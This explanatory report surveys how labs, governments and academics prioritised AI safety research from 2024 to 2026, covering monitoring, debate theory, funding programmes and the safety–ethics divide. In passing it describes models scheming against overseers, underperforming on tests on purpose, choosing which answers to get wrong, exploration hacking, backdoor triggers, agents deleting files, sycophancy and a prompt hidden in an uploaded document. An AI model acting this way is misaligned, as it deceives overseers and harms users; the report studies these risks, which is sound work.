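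Labs already use activations for routine monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes possible problems to automated investigators. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models. The classifiers look for specific kinds of problems and do not try to explain the model's reasoning, so they are less ambitious than the Jacobian lens but easier to use at scale.

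### Why labs favour this work

Much of this research requires access that only a developer has. Nobody outside Anthropic could have retrained an early version of Opus 4.8 without the company's permission, and an outside tester who can only send prompts to a model cannot swap its activations. Labs also see failures first. OpenAI, for example, discovered the problems with its long-running model because its staff were using it before release.

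However, access explains less than it might seem to. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on public models with two to seven billion parameters, which a university or government institute could also train. Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Outsiders could do much alignment and interpretability research, though they could not be sure that their findings applied to the latest closed models.

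Labs also have a commercial reason to do alignment research, because a better-aligned model is often a better product. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose a user's data, and that it handles dangerous requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. Customers would pay for all of these improvements even if they didn't care about AI safety.

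### The charge that safety research is product development

Critics accuse labs of "safetywashing", or presenting work they would have done anyway as a contribution to safety. The research described here gives them some support. Hallucination and sycophancy, two of the ten failures that Anthropic's agents worked on, annoy ordinary users. The agents also had to discard any method that made the model significantly less capable. The rule is reasonable, since a model that refuses every request would be safe but useless. But it also excluded any fix that would have been worth a significant loss of capability.

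The labs can reply that useful products and safe models depend on solving the same problem. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* argues that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and favours experiments in many directions. An agent that ignores the limits of its task and deletes a customer's files is a commercial nuisance, but a more capable agent with the same fault could cause a disaster. Researchers can study the fault now, while the consequences are small.

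Labs have also taken costly safety measures that do not improve their products. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its stricter security caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions followed a serious incident that also threatened the company's reputation, so they are weaker evidence of what a lab would do for safety without such an incident.

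A better test of the charge is what happens to safety properties that customers do not notice. Few users care whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, and monitorability declined in Astra while many properties they do care about improved. OpenAI investigated the decline, published it and added costly monitoring. A company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to take these steps, although OpenAI did still release the model.

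## What academics and nonprofit researchers prioritise

Researchers at universities and nonprofits do not share a single agenda. Some study loss of control, some robustness and security, and others fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems already do. Critics suspect labs of choosing safety topics that also improve their products, which academic and nonprofit researchers have less reason to do.

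Suppose a city uses an AI agent to decide applications for housing benefit. A researcher who studies loss of control would ask whether the agent behaves differently when nobody seems to be checking, mainly because a much more capable agent with the same fault could be dangerous. A security researcher would try to win approval by hiding an instruction in an uploaded bank statement. A fairness researcher would check whether the agent rejects disabled applicants more often, whether rejected applicants can find out why and appeal, and whether the city should be using the agent at all.

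Published research divides in a similar way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared safety and ethics papers and found that words about racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers, while words about catastrophic risk, backdoors and errors on unfamiliar data appeared almost exclusively in the safety papers. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing or judging it, but safety researchers rarely do.

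Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count both loss of control and security as "safety", but the two kinds of work rest on different assumptions. A defence against hidden instructions is useful whatever the model's own tendencies, while much research on loss of control matters only if future models may pursue goals that nobody gave them. That possibility also interests theorists. For instance, the nonprofit Resolution plans to combine mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with AI automation to work on alignment, according to Reed.

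### What experts would fund next

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, grouped into 20 categories. Earlier overviews, such as the 2025 Singapore Consensus, had described the field without ranking its topics. The survey went to 515 people, mainly researchers who had published in these areas, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who gave details about themselves, roughly half were academics, most of the others worked in industry or for nonprofits, and only one worked mainly for a government.

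Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area. The statement on *importance* was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on *tractability* was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

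| Rank | Research area | Importance | People rating importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 3 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 3 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 9 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
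| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 14 | 4.20 | 17.40 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 8 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| 74 | Why very large networks can still generalise | 2.00 | 3 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training algorithms tend to favour | 2.67 | 3 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
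| 76 | Mathematics of the training process | 2.00 | 3 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Six of the top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and nine of the top 15 concern evaluation, detection or monitoring. The bottom three all concern theory about how neural networks learn. The respondents would put new money into weapons and cyber evaluations, which the British and American institutes already run. These results are evidence against the idea that governments test models while independent researchers prefer alignment.

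But "evaluation" covers more than governments' misuse tests. Of the six evaluation areas in the top ten, three concern weapons or cyberattacks, two concern models that deceive people or hide their abilities, and one concerns groups of interacting agents. An alignment researcher could support the last three without caring much about misuse.

The scoring also contributed a lot to the low rank of alignment methods. Respondents considered debate and eliciting latent knowledge about as important as evaluation methodology, but doubted that $10 million would achieve as much. A two-year budget of that size is better suited to building a benchmark than to seeking a mathematical breakthrough. The scoring also lowered the rank of some security work. Access control scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, the largest gap in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas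 need larger and longer programmes, which usually depend on government money.

The exact ranks mean little because so few people rated each area. Only three rated weapons evaluations, which came second with a score of 20.22. If a fourth person had given it 3 for both importance and tractability, its score would have fallen to 17 and its rank to about fifteenth. There is stronger evidence that respondents valued evaluation research in general. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden abilities, which came sixth, and 14 or 15 rated evaluation methodology. Both areas were among the five on which respondents agreed most. But respondents may have favoured their own specialisms, which O'Brien and colleagues could not check because the survey was anonymous.

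The survey does not show what fairness researchers prioritise, because O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, including all 20 on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The omission does not mean experts think these areas unimportant. Even with enough ratings, though, these areas might have scored badly, since an agent that wrongly refuses housing benefit to thousands of disabled people could do serious harm without reaching the survey's threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

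### Three meanings of alignment

Fairness researchers sometimes say they work on alignment too. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that "alignment" covers at least three ideals, which differ in what people want to align and what they want to align it with.

*Task Reliability* means that a system does what its developers want. A chatbot that invents a court case is misaligned in this sense because it has done its job badly. *Social Judiciousness* concerns a system's effects in the setting where people use it. A recommendation system that gets the clicks its developers want is reliable, but it is misaligned in this second sense if it also makes its users more polarised. *Takeover Avoidance* concerns what powerful future systems will try to bring about. A system is misaligned in this sense if it works towards outcomes that people do not want, perhaps while hiding this until nobody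 can stop it.

Jha and colleagues use hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, to show how these ideals can conflict. Reducing hallucination serves the first two ideals because it makes a chatbot more reliable and may limit the spread of misinformation. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also understand its own situation better. If its goals are bad, it could then scheme more effectively against its overseers, or deliberately underperform in a safety test. Someone worried about AI takeover might therefore want protection against these dangers before supporting the improvement.

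Jha and colleagues argue that reducing hallucinations could make models better at scheming, but they leave it to future experiments to measure whether it does. The argument is very broad, since almost anything that makes a model more competent could help it scheme. A more specific example is training a model to keep its chain of thought inoffensive, which may please users but can make the chain of thought less useful to monitors.

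Jha and colleagues accept that filtering training data and having outsiders test models can serve all three ideals, but they argue that someone still has to decide what the outsiders test. An auditor could carefully check whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the main concern was racial bias, or the other way round. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and to evaluating models, but according to Jha and colleagues it does not distinguish between these kinds of audit.

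The claim that governments neglect alignment is therefore hard to judge until its author says which kind of alignment they mean. For Task Reliability, the claim looks weak, because much of NIST's work on benchmarks and monitoring is about whether systems do what they are supposed to do. For Social Judiciousness, the evidence would include the work of equality and consumer regulators, which a comparison of AI testing institutes leaves out. For Takeover Avoidance, the claim fits the US centre's published remit quite well, but not the UK institute's agenda.

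The same applies to labs. The ten failures that Anthropic's automated researchers tried to fix cover all three ideals, so it would be unfair to count all ten for a lab but only takeover research for a government.

### How separate safety and ethics research are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled papers and authors according to which keywords appeared, then mapped who had co-written papers, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

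Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, either AI safety or AI ethics. A chain of co-authors up to five links long connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. The expected figure would be 21.5% if researchers were labelled "safety" or "ethics" at random.

Safety and ethics research are separate, but less so than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. They also emphasise that contact depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields. Most of this concentration arises because a few AI researchers have a great many co-authors. It has little to do with safety and ethics, since the share was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels.

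Counting co-authorships also misses researchers who read each other's work without writing together. To find such engagement, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model grade the full text of nearly all the safety and ethics papers in their dataset. It classified 95.4% as not engaging with the other field in any depth. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, while 59 built a joint account of a problem. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack, but most papers in both fields did not engage with the other in depth. The grades are rough, since the researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they reconsidered their own after reading its reasons.

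The overlap between the two fields was often about whose values an AI system should follow. Both also study how to explain a model's decisions and how to build benchmarks that measure the right thing. About a fifth of the papers that did not address the other field dealt with robustness, but none of the 59 joint papers did.

Ethics and safety researchers are divided partly by a dispute over resources. Many ethics researchers argue that speculation about future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, often members of marginalised groups. Safety researchers sometimes complain in return that engineers cannot tell from calls for justice or inclusion what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller describe both arguments without taking a side. The safety researchers' complaint is weakest where a remedy does not require changing the model, such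 as the right to appeal that the city in the earlier example could give people.

Governments' and labs' safety agendas may look much alike to a fairness researcher. The counts of corporate and academic papers showed companies losing interest in bias, and the US centre concentrates on national security. Roytburg and Miller similarly complain that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness. The contrast between government testing and labs' alignment research is partly a disagreement within the safety community about how to prevent severe harm.

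### A case for less alignment research

In June 2026, Stephen Casper told Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He nevertheless puts the chance of doom at 5–10% and supports a pause in AI development. Casper is a computer scientist who studies how to keep AI models safe when someone tampers with them. He has been a researcher in residence at the UK AI Security Institute and is joining Harvard as a professor of public policy.

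Casper's *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025) argues that alignment is enough for safety only if the people who control AI are responsible and well-meaning, and if interactions among many systems and institutions don't cause a disaster. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which are dangerous because they reliably do what their users want. Better alignment could also speed up AI development, make misuse more harmful and give the leading companies more power. He would rather researchers helped build government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

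Casper also says that by the end of 2023 researchers understood the causes of three later incidents well enough to prevent them. In 2025 and early 2026, a version of ChatGPT flattered users so much that it sometimes encouraged suicide, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later produced nude images of real people on request. He expects 10 or 100 catastrophes from carelessness or malice for every one that a developer causes while following the best available practices.

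Alignment researchers usually answer that their work is necessary but not sufficient. One commenter on Casper's essay compared it to the safety equipment in high-security biology laboratories, which was worth inventing even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions. Some people can develop safety methods while others campaign for their use, so the two need not compete. Casper replied that he objects only to how much of the field's effort goes into alignment methods, and that existing methods are more likely than not already good enough.

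Most alignment researchers would reject that last claim. Jan Leike of Anthropic is more optimistic than many of them, but he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the risk depends heavily on effort, and has written that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

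Casper and Shapira traced much of their disagreement to whether people will get second chances. Casper thinks developers can usually fix a fault after it has done some damage. Shapira thinks a misaligned superintelligence would leave no opportunity to try again. If he is right, it matters much less that past failures were easy to fix.

The attack on Hugging Face took place a month after the interview. Casper had predicted that a rogue AI would come from a reckless developer or someone using an open model, but the agents in this attack belonged to a leading lab and were taking part in a safety evaluation. He could reply that properly isolating such tests is a well-known precaution. OpenAI was also able to tighten its security afterwards, so in this case there was a second chance.

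## Alignment research that governments fund or do themselves

Some governments fund research on alignment methods, although Casper would like researchers to put less effort into these methods and more into building government capacity. The UK AI Security Institute has its own alignment team and funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project. Another British agency funds work on AI systems whose plans people can check mathematically, and US agencies have funded related research on robustness.

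### From a safety case to a problem for specialists

In May 2025, AISI's alignment team published a research agenda, a day after the institute released a less detailed general one. AISI wrote that no known technical safety measure would be reliable for AI more capable than artificial general intelligence, which is AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual work. The team also thought that alignment researchers struggled to tell which problems mattered most, so they tended to choose ones that were theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on.

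The team proposed a more systematic approach, in which it takes a promising alignment method and sketches the safety case that a developer who used the method would have to make. The team looks for steps in the argument that nobody can yet support, and tries to turn each one into a well-defined problem in an existing discipline, such as complexity theory. It can then fund specialists in that discipline who have never worked on alignment.

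The first sketch was for debate, a technique in which two models argue before a weaker judge. A developer who trained a model this way would have to defend four claims, and the team had ideas for supporting each one.

| Claim | What could make it false | Proposed research |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the models to play the debate game well | "Exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it | Learning theory, which studies when training finds the best strategy |
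| Playing well means giving correct answers | Arguments that are too hard to refute, or judges who are consistently wrong about some topics | New debate rules, and studies of human judges |
| The model behaves similarly after release | Real questions that differ from the training questions | Continued training during use |
| Being right most of the time is safe enough | A single wrong answer that causes a disaster | Averaging many outputs so that nobody relies on just one |

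The sketch lets people work in parallel. A mathematician can study the second claim while assuming somebody else will deal with the first. The team thought ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of known problems.

One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to work but was glad it had led to problems useful for other methods too. The reader also worried that some of the problems were too broad. Any human error can look systematic under a detailed enough model of human judgement, so "systematic human error" could grow to include most of the alignment problem. The team replied that it would assume only that people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions. The debate rules would then have to detect when those errors could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty in those cases.

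The team began with honesty because a deceptive model could hide the information people need to keep it safe. People could also ask an honest model whether a plan would cause harm. An honest model could still give bad advice, but the team expected honesty to be easier to define and check than other aspects of alignment.

The institute also studies control, which does not require a model to be honest. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that current control methods do not seem to scale reliably past a certain level of AI capability, because human auditors can no longer cope.

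### Guarantees that hold with enough resources

The alignment team hoped to prove *asymptotic guarantees*. Resolution, the nonprofit that several of the team's researchers later left to set up, defines such a guarantee as an assurance that the chance of unsafe behaviour will become tolerably low if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. For a model that answers questions, let n be the amount of resources and ε the error rate that a developer will accept. For every ε above zero, there must be some amount N such that:

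P(wrong answer) ≤ ε whenever n ≥ N

This was a compromise between experiments on current models, which may reveal too little about future ones, and a full mathematical proof that a particular neural network is safe, which may be too hard to achieve. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the institute's alignment fund, argues on AISI's website that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. A training process that searches for high scores will tend to find any gap in a method that only seemed to work in tests.

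But a guarantee of this kind need not specify how large N is, and N could be too large for any developer to reach in practice. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. The team therefore has to assume that training finds the best strategy and look for separate evidence that it does.

Even a proven guarantee allows some error rate ε. Suppose ε is 0.1% and a model answers a million questions, ten of which determine whether something dangerous goes ahead. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, the chance that any of those ten answers is wrong is about 1%. But a model that could choose which questions to get wrong could miss all ten and still satisfy the guarantee, which UK AISI calls the worst case for safety.

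### An argument that is easy to make and hard to refute

Debate has another problem, which affects the second claim in the table. In the earlier example of a 50,000-step calculation, the critic could win because it could work out the correct result at the halfway point. In an *obfuscated argument*, the critic knows there is a mistake but cannot find it.

Suppose a company asks whether any secret password opens a back door into its software. A password is a string of 64 zeros and ones. The software scrambles whatever a user types and opens the back door if the result matches a stored value. Each possible result comes from exactly one password, so exactly one password must work. But nobody knows a practical way to reverse the scrambling.

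A dishonest model, the prover, claims that no password works. It supports this by claiming that no password starting with 0 works and that no password starting with 1 works. One of these two claims is false, but the critic can't tell which, so it has to guess. The prover then splits the disputed claim in the same way by the second digit, then the third, and so on. After 64 rounds only one password is left, and the judge tries it. The critic had a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of reaching the real password, so this one almost certainly fails and the prover appears to have been right.

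The critic would have to find the password to be sure of winning. Each extra digit adds one round to the prover's argument but doubles the number of passwords the critic may have to search.

| Digits in the password | Rounds of argument | Possible passwords | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
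| 64 | 64 | 18 quintillion | 585 years |
| 80 | 80 | 1.2 million quintillion | 38 million years |

The prover can produce its argument in polynomial time, but an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute it. Questioning the prover more closely would not help, because it does not have the password either.

In this example the critic could explain the scrambling to the judge. The problem is serious when the critic has good reason to believe something but can't explain it briefly, perhaps because it has learned from millions of programs that a certain kind of code usually has a flaw. Training that rewards the winner would then reward the dishonest model. UK AISI acknowledged that, in theory, debate would not be expected to converge even to approximate honesty unless researchers solved this problem.

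The team's proposed solution was *prover-estimator debate*, in which the second model estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to pick out the false one. It can give each half of the passwords a 50% chance of containing the right one, which is accurate given the information it has. The prover gains only if it can show that one of these estimates is wrong.

This solution may work only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny errors in the estimates. The password argument is unstable. Each password is almost certain to fail, yet one of them works, so errors too small for a judge to notice could add up to the wrong conclusion. The team wanted experiments to test whether instability is common in practice and whether obfuscated arguments appear at all in debates between real AI systems.

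### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, with more than £15 million, to get specialists to work on problems like these. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented it as a way to protect the public from the most serious risks of AI. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also describes alignment as a way to reduce lack of trust, a major barrier to AI adoption.

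By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also get computing credits and advice from the institute's alignment team.

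Many of the projects apply an established discipline to alignment, as the 2025 agenda proposed. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are using the theory of incentives and information to design rules for deployed AI systems. They ask, for example, how an AI's behaviour changes if its designers make it forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Developers normally cannot predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on, and this algorithm might let them steer training away from misaligned ones.

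A third grant went to LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it develops hidden aims.

The institute had planned to open a second round in summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* had replaced this plan with a notice that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason for the change. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Resolution launched in June. Some of the people who had run the fund left for it, which may have contributed to the decision.

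AISI still had an alignment team in October 2026, when its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed a vacancy on the team for someone to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. That work sounds more immediate than proofs about debate, though a single vacancy is weak evidence of a change in direction. AISI has also offered smaller grants, of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, through its Challenge Fund, which covers its wider research priorities. It asked for research that would not happen without the money.

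### Company money in a government fund

The Alignment Project's public funders include UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed, as did several investment funds and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

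OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, or 21%. The other £21.4 million would pay for about 48 projects of average size. The British government paid only part of that £21.4 million, so its contribution must be less than 9% of the £240 million it had already planned to give UK AISI over four years.

The companies seem to have had less effect on which topics the fund supports. UK AISI had written the research questions and launched the fund before OpenAI joined. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, a philanthropic organisation administers OpenAI's contribution, and OpenAI says that it does not influence the selection process. Its money pays for more of the projects that the institute has vetted. Anthropic and Amazon joined at the start and could have had more influence, but the first grants do not look like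 product development, since they include funding for economists to study the theory of forgetting.

Companies may still benefit, since they get credit for supporting independent research and can use the methods it produces. OpenAI also said it wanted to support ideas that might not fit any one organisation's plans, including research that would matter if today's main methods stopped working. This would be a good reason for a lab to give money to a government fund instead of spending it all on its own researchers. The government largely chose the topic, and the companies helped determine how much research the fund could pay for.

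### Other public funders

ARIA, which the UK government set up to fund high-risk research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. Safeguarded AI aims to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it.

Suppose an AI system manages an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen, such as an overloaded power line. The AI proposes a plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification according to the model. A much simpler program checks the proof, and operators reject any plan whose proof fails. If the model and the specification are right, an approved plan will not cause an overload, even if the AI is misaligned. Critics can object that getting both right is very demanding, because a proof about the model does not cover a fault that the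 engineers left out. The method also looks less suitable for tasks such as medical advice, where nobody can write a complete specification.

In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed Safeguarded AI as a current programme with funding open. The programme's teams include experts in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what it should, and experts in how to use such methods in society.

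The US has supported related research, mainly to make AI dependable and secure. The White House called for work similar to the Alignment Project a week before the British launch, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommends a programme on interpretability, control and robustness led by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with help from the US testing centre and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The White House argued that people cannot predict AI systems whose inner workings they do not understand, which makes them hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It therefore wanted some of the same research as the labs' alignment teams, partly so that the armed forces could rely on AI more. The plan did not allocate any money.

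Older American programmes focused on attackers. DARPA announced GARD in 2019 to develop defences against inputs altered to fool a model. The same year, IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, announced TrojAI to look for hidden triggers planted in trained models. Both fit the government's interest in security better than concern about AI systems with their own goals. But TrojAI's methods might also help find a model that behaves well until it receives a particular signal, even if nobody planted the trigger.

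NSF came closer to alignment with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that invited proposals in 2023 and early 2024. This programme also mixed public and private money, with part of it coming from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). NSF invests more than $700 million a year in AI, according to its *Super Intelligence*. The $20 million would be less than 3% of that even if NSF had spent it all in one year, although other NSF grants may support relevant work under different names.

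### Exceptions or a pattern?

The British government supports alignment research as well as work on testing and misuse. UK AISI has done alignment research itself and paid others to do it, while ARIA separately funds a larger programme based on different ideas.

Other governments provide less support. Canada and Australia contributed to the British fund, and CIFAR, the research organisation that handled Canada's share, put it at up to $1 million for Canadian researchers. In the US, government interest in interpretability and robustness comes mostly from research and defence agencies, so looking only at the US testing centre would understate it.

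Some of the British work also depended on a few people who could have done it elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that some of the institute's work is good because it takes place inside government, and some because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. Work on the theory of debate seems to belong to the second group, because it requires no secret intelligence or legal powers and Irving now leads similar research at Resolution.

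Private donors can also outspend governments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a single grant with $108 million guaranteed and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part is about three times the size of the Alignment Project's £27 million fund (about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution), which combines money from the British government, two other governments, four technology companies and several philanthropic funders.

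## Whether government and lab priorities converged between 2024 and 2026

The British government's support for alignment research suggests that at least one government has moved towards the topics labs study. Labs have also taken up topics that governments favour, such as testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Whether priorities converged depends on whether one compares the topics the two sides study, the methods they use, or the way they divide their effort.

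*Convergence of topics* means governments and labs come to study the same problems. Comparing agendas from different years would show it, for instance if a topic that only labs listed in 2024 appeared in a government's plans by 2026.

*Convergence of methods* means that governments and labs come to study a problem in the same way. An institute and a lab might both work on agents that deceive their overseers but use different methods, with the institute only counting how often this happens and the lab retraining the model to stop it. Evidence of convergence would be published government experiments that change a model's training, or lab decisions that rely on outside tests.

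*Convergence of effort* means that governments and labs come to divide their staff and money between research topics in more similar proportions. Showing this would require figures for each side's staff and spending by topic in at least two years.

Governments and labs can come to research more of the same topics without the shares of staff they assign to each topic becoming more similar. Suppose a government institute and a lab each have 100 researchers in 2024, with 10 at the institute and 70 at the lab working on loss of control. By 2026, the institute has hired another 20 people for loss of control and the lab another 100. The institute has tripled its staff on the topic, raising their share of its researchers from 10% to 25%. But the lab's share has risen from 70% to 85%, so the gap is still 60 percentage points.

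### Positions in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The UK was concerned about loss of control before its institute opened. In October 2023, the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as risks of frontier AI, and encouraged labs to publish their safety policies. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all" (quoted in McKeon, 2025, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*).

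The US institute's early role was closer to standards work. Investing News' *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes its original job as developing standards for transparent, robust and reliable models, assessing risks and publishing safety benchmarks.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Tests of cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities, and of safeguards; first plans for loss-of-control safety cases | Eleven strands, including control and alignment; no focus on bias or free speech | Tests for sabotage and unsanctioned attacks; advice on labs' technical practices |
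| US centre | Standards, risk assessment and benchmarks; joint tests with the UK | Voluntary standards; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; study of foreign systems | Much the same tasks under a new name |
| Frontier labs | Policies with thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and automated AI research | More companies with such policies; research plans covering misuse and misalignment | More testing agreements with governments; OpenAI's safety documentation for training runs |

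The labs began moving towards government subjects early in this period. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not. These policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that call for extra precautions. METR found thresholds in every policy it studied in August 2024. Some thresholds cover help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which governments also test for, and others cover models that replicate themselves or automate AI research.

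Labs also opened their models to outside evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute says that it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The British institute later made agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft too. Some of this movement may reflect legal pressure as well as changed priorities. By December 2025, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, contained guidance relevant to the labs' policies.

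The UK institute moved in the other direction, from measuring loss-of-control risks to trying to reduce them. In August 2024 it announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control. In March 2025 it set out how it would approach technical solutions to misuse and loss of control. By November it was publishing alignment tests of Claude models, including a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

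When the institute changed its name in February 2025, it gained a criminal misuse team and the government emphasised crime and national security, which seemed to be a move away from convergence. The technology secretary insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Its work on loss of control did continue, and the agenda published three months later had strands on control and alignment, but the department said the institute would no longer focus on bias. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' research on bias was dwindling at about the same time, so the two sides also became more alike in giving the topic less attention.

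Journalists disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed in June 2025. Investing News called it a sharp departure, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the primary role was "more or less the same". FedScoop was right about the daily work, because the renamed centre continued to test models, write guidance and make voluntary agreements with developers. But its purpose changed to include studying foreign systems and resisting foreign regulation, neither of which brought it closer to the labs' alignment teams.

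### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, divide the field into three areas:

- *Development* covers specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does.
- *Assessment* covers measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, including measurement science, tests for dangerous abilities and loss of control, and secure facilities for outside testers.
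- *Control* covers monitoring a system after it has been created and intervening when needed, tracking how AI systems spread and interact, and helping society adapt.

"Control" here has a broader meaning than it usually does in AI control research. The division fits the familiar contrast between labs and governments fairly well, since labs have the most influence over development, government institutes have concentrated on assessment, and both have reasons to work on control.

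The contributors included three people from UK AISI and others from the Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also contributed, as did researchers from Chinese universities. All contributed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. Nobody from the US centre or NIST is listed as a contributor, although the planning committee drew on NIST's work for the first draft.

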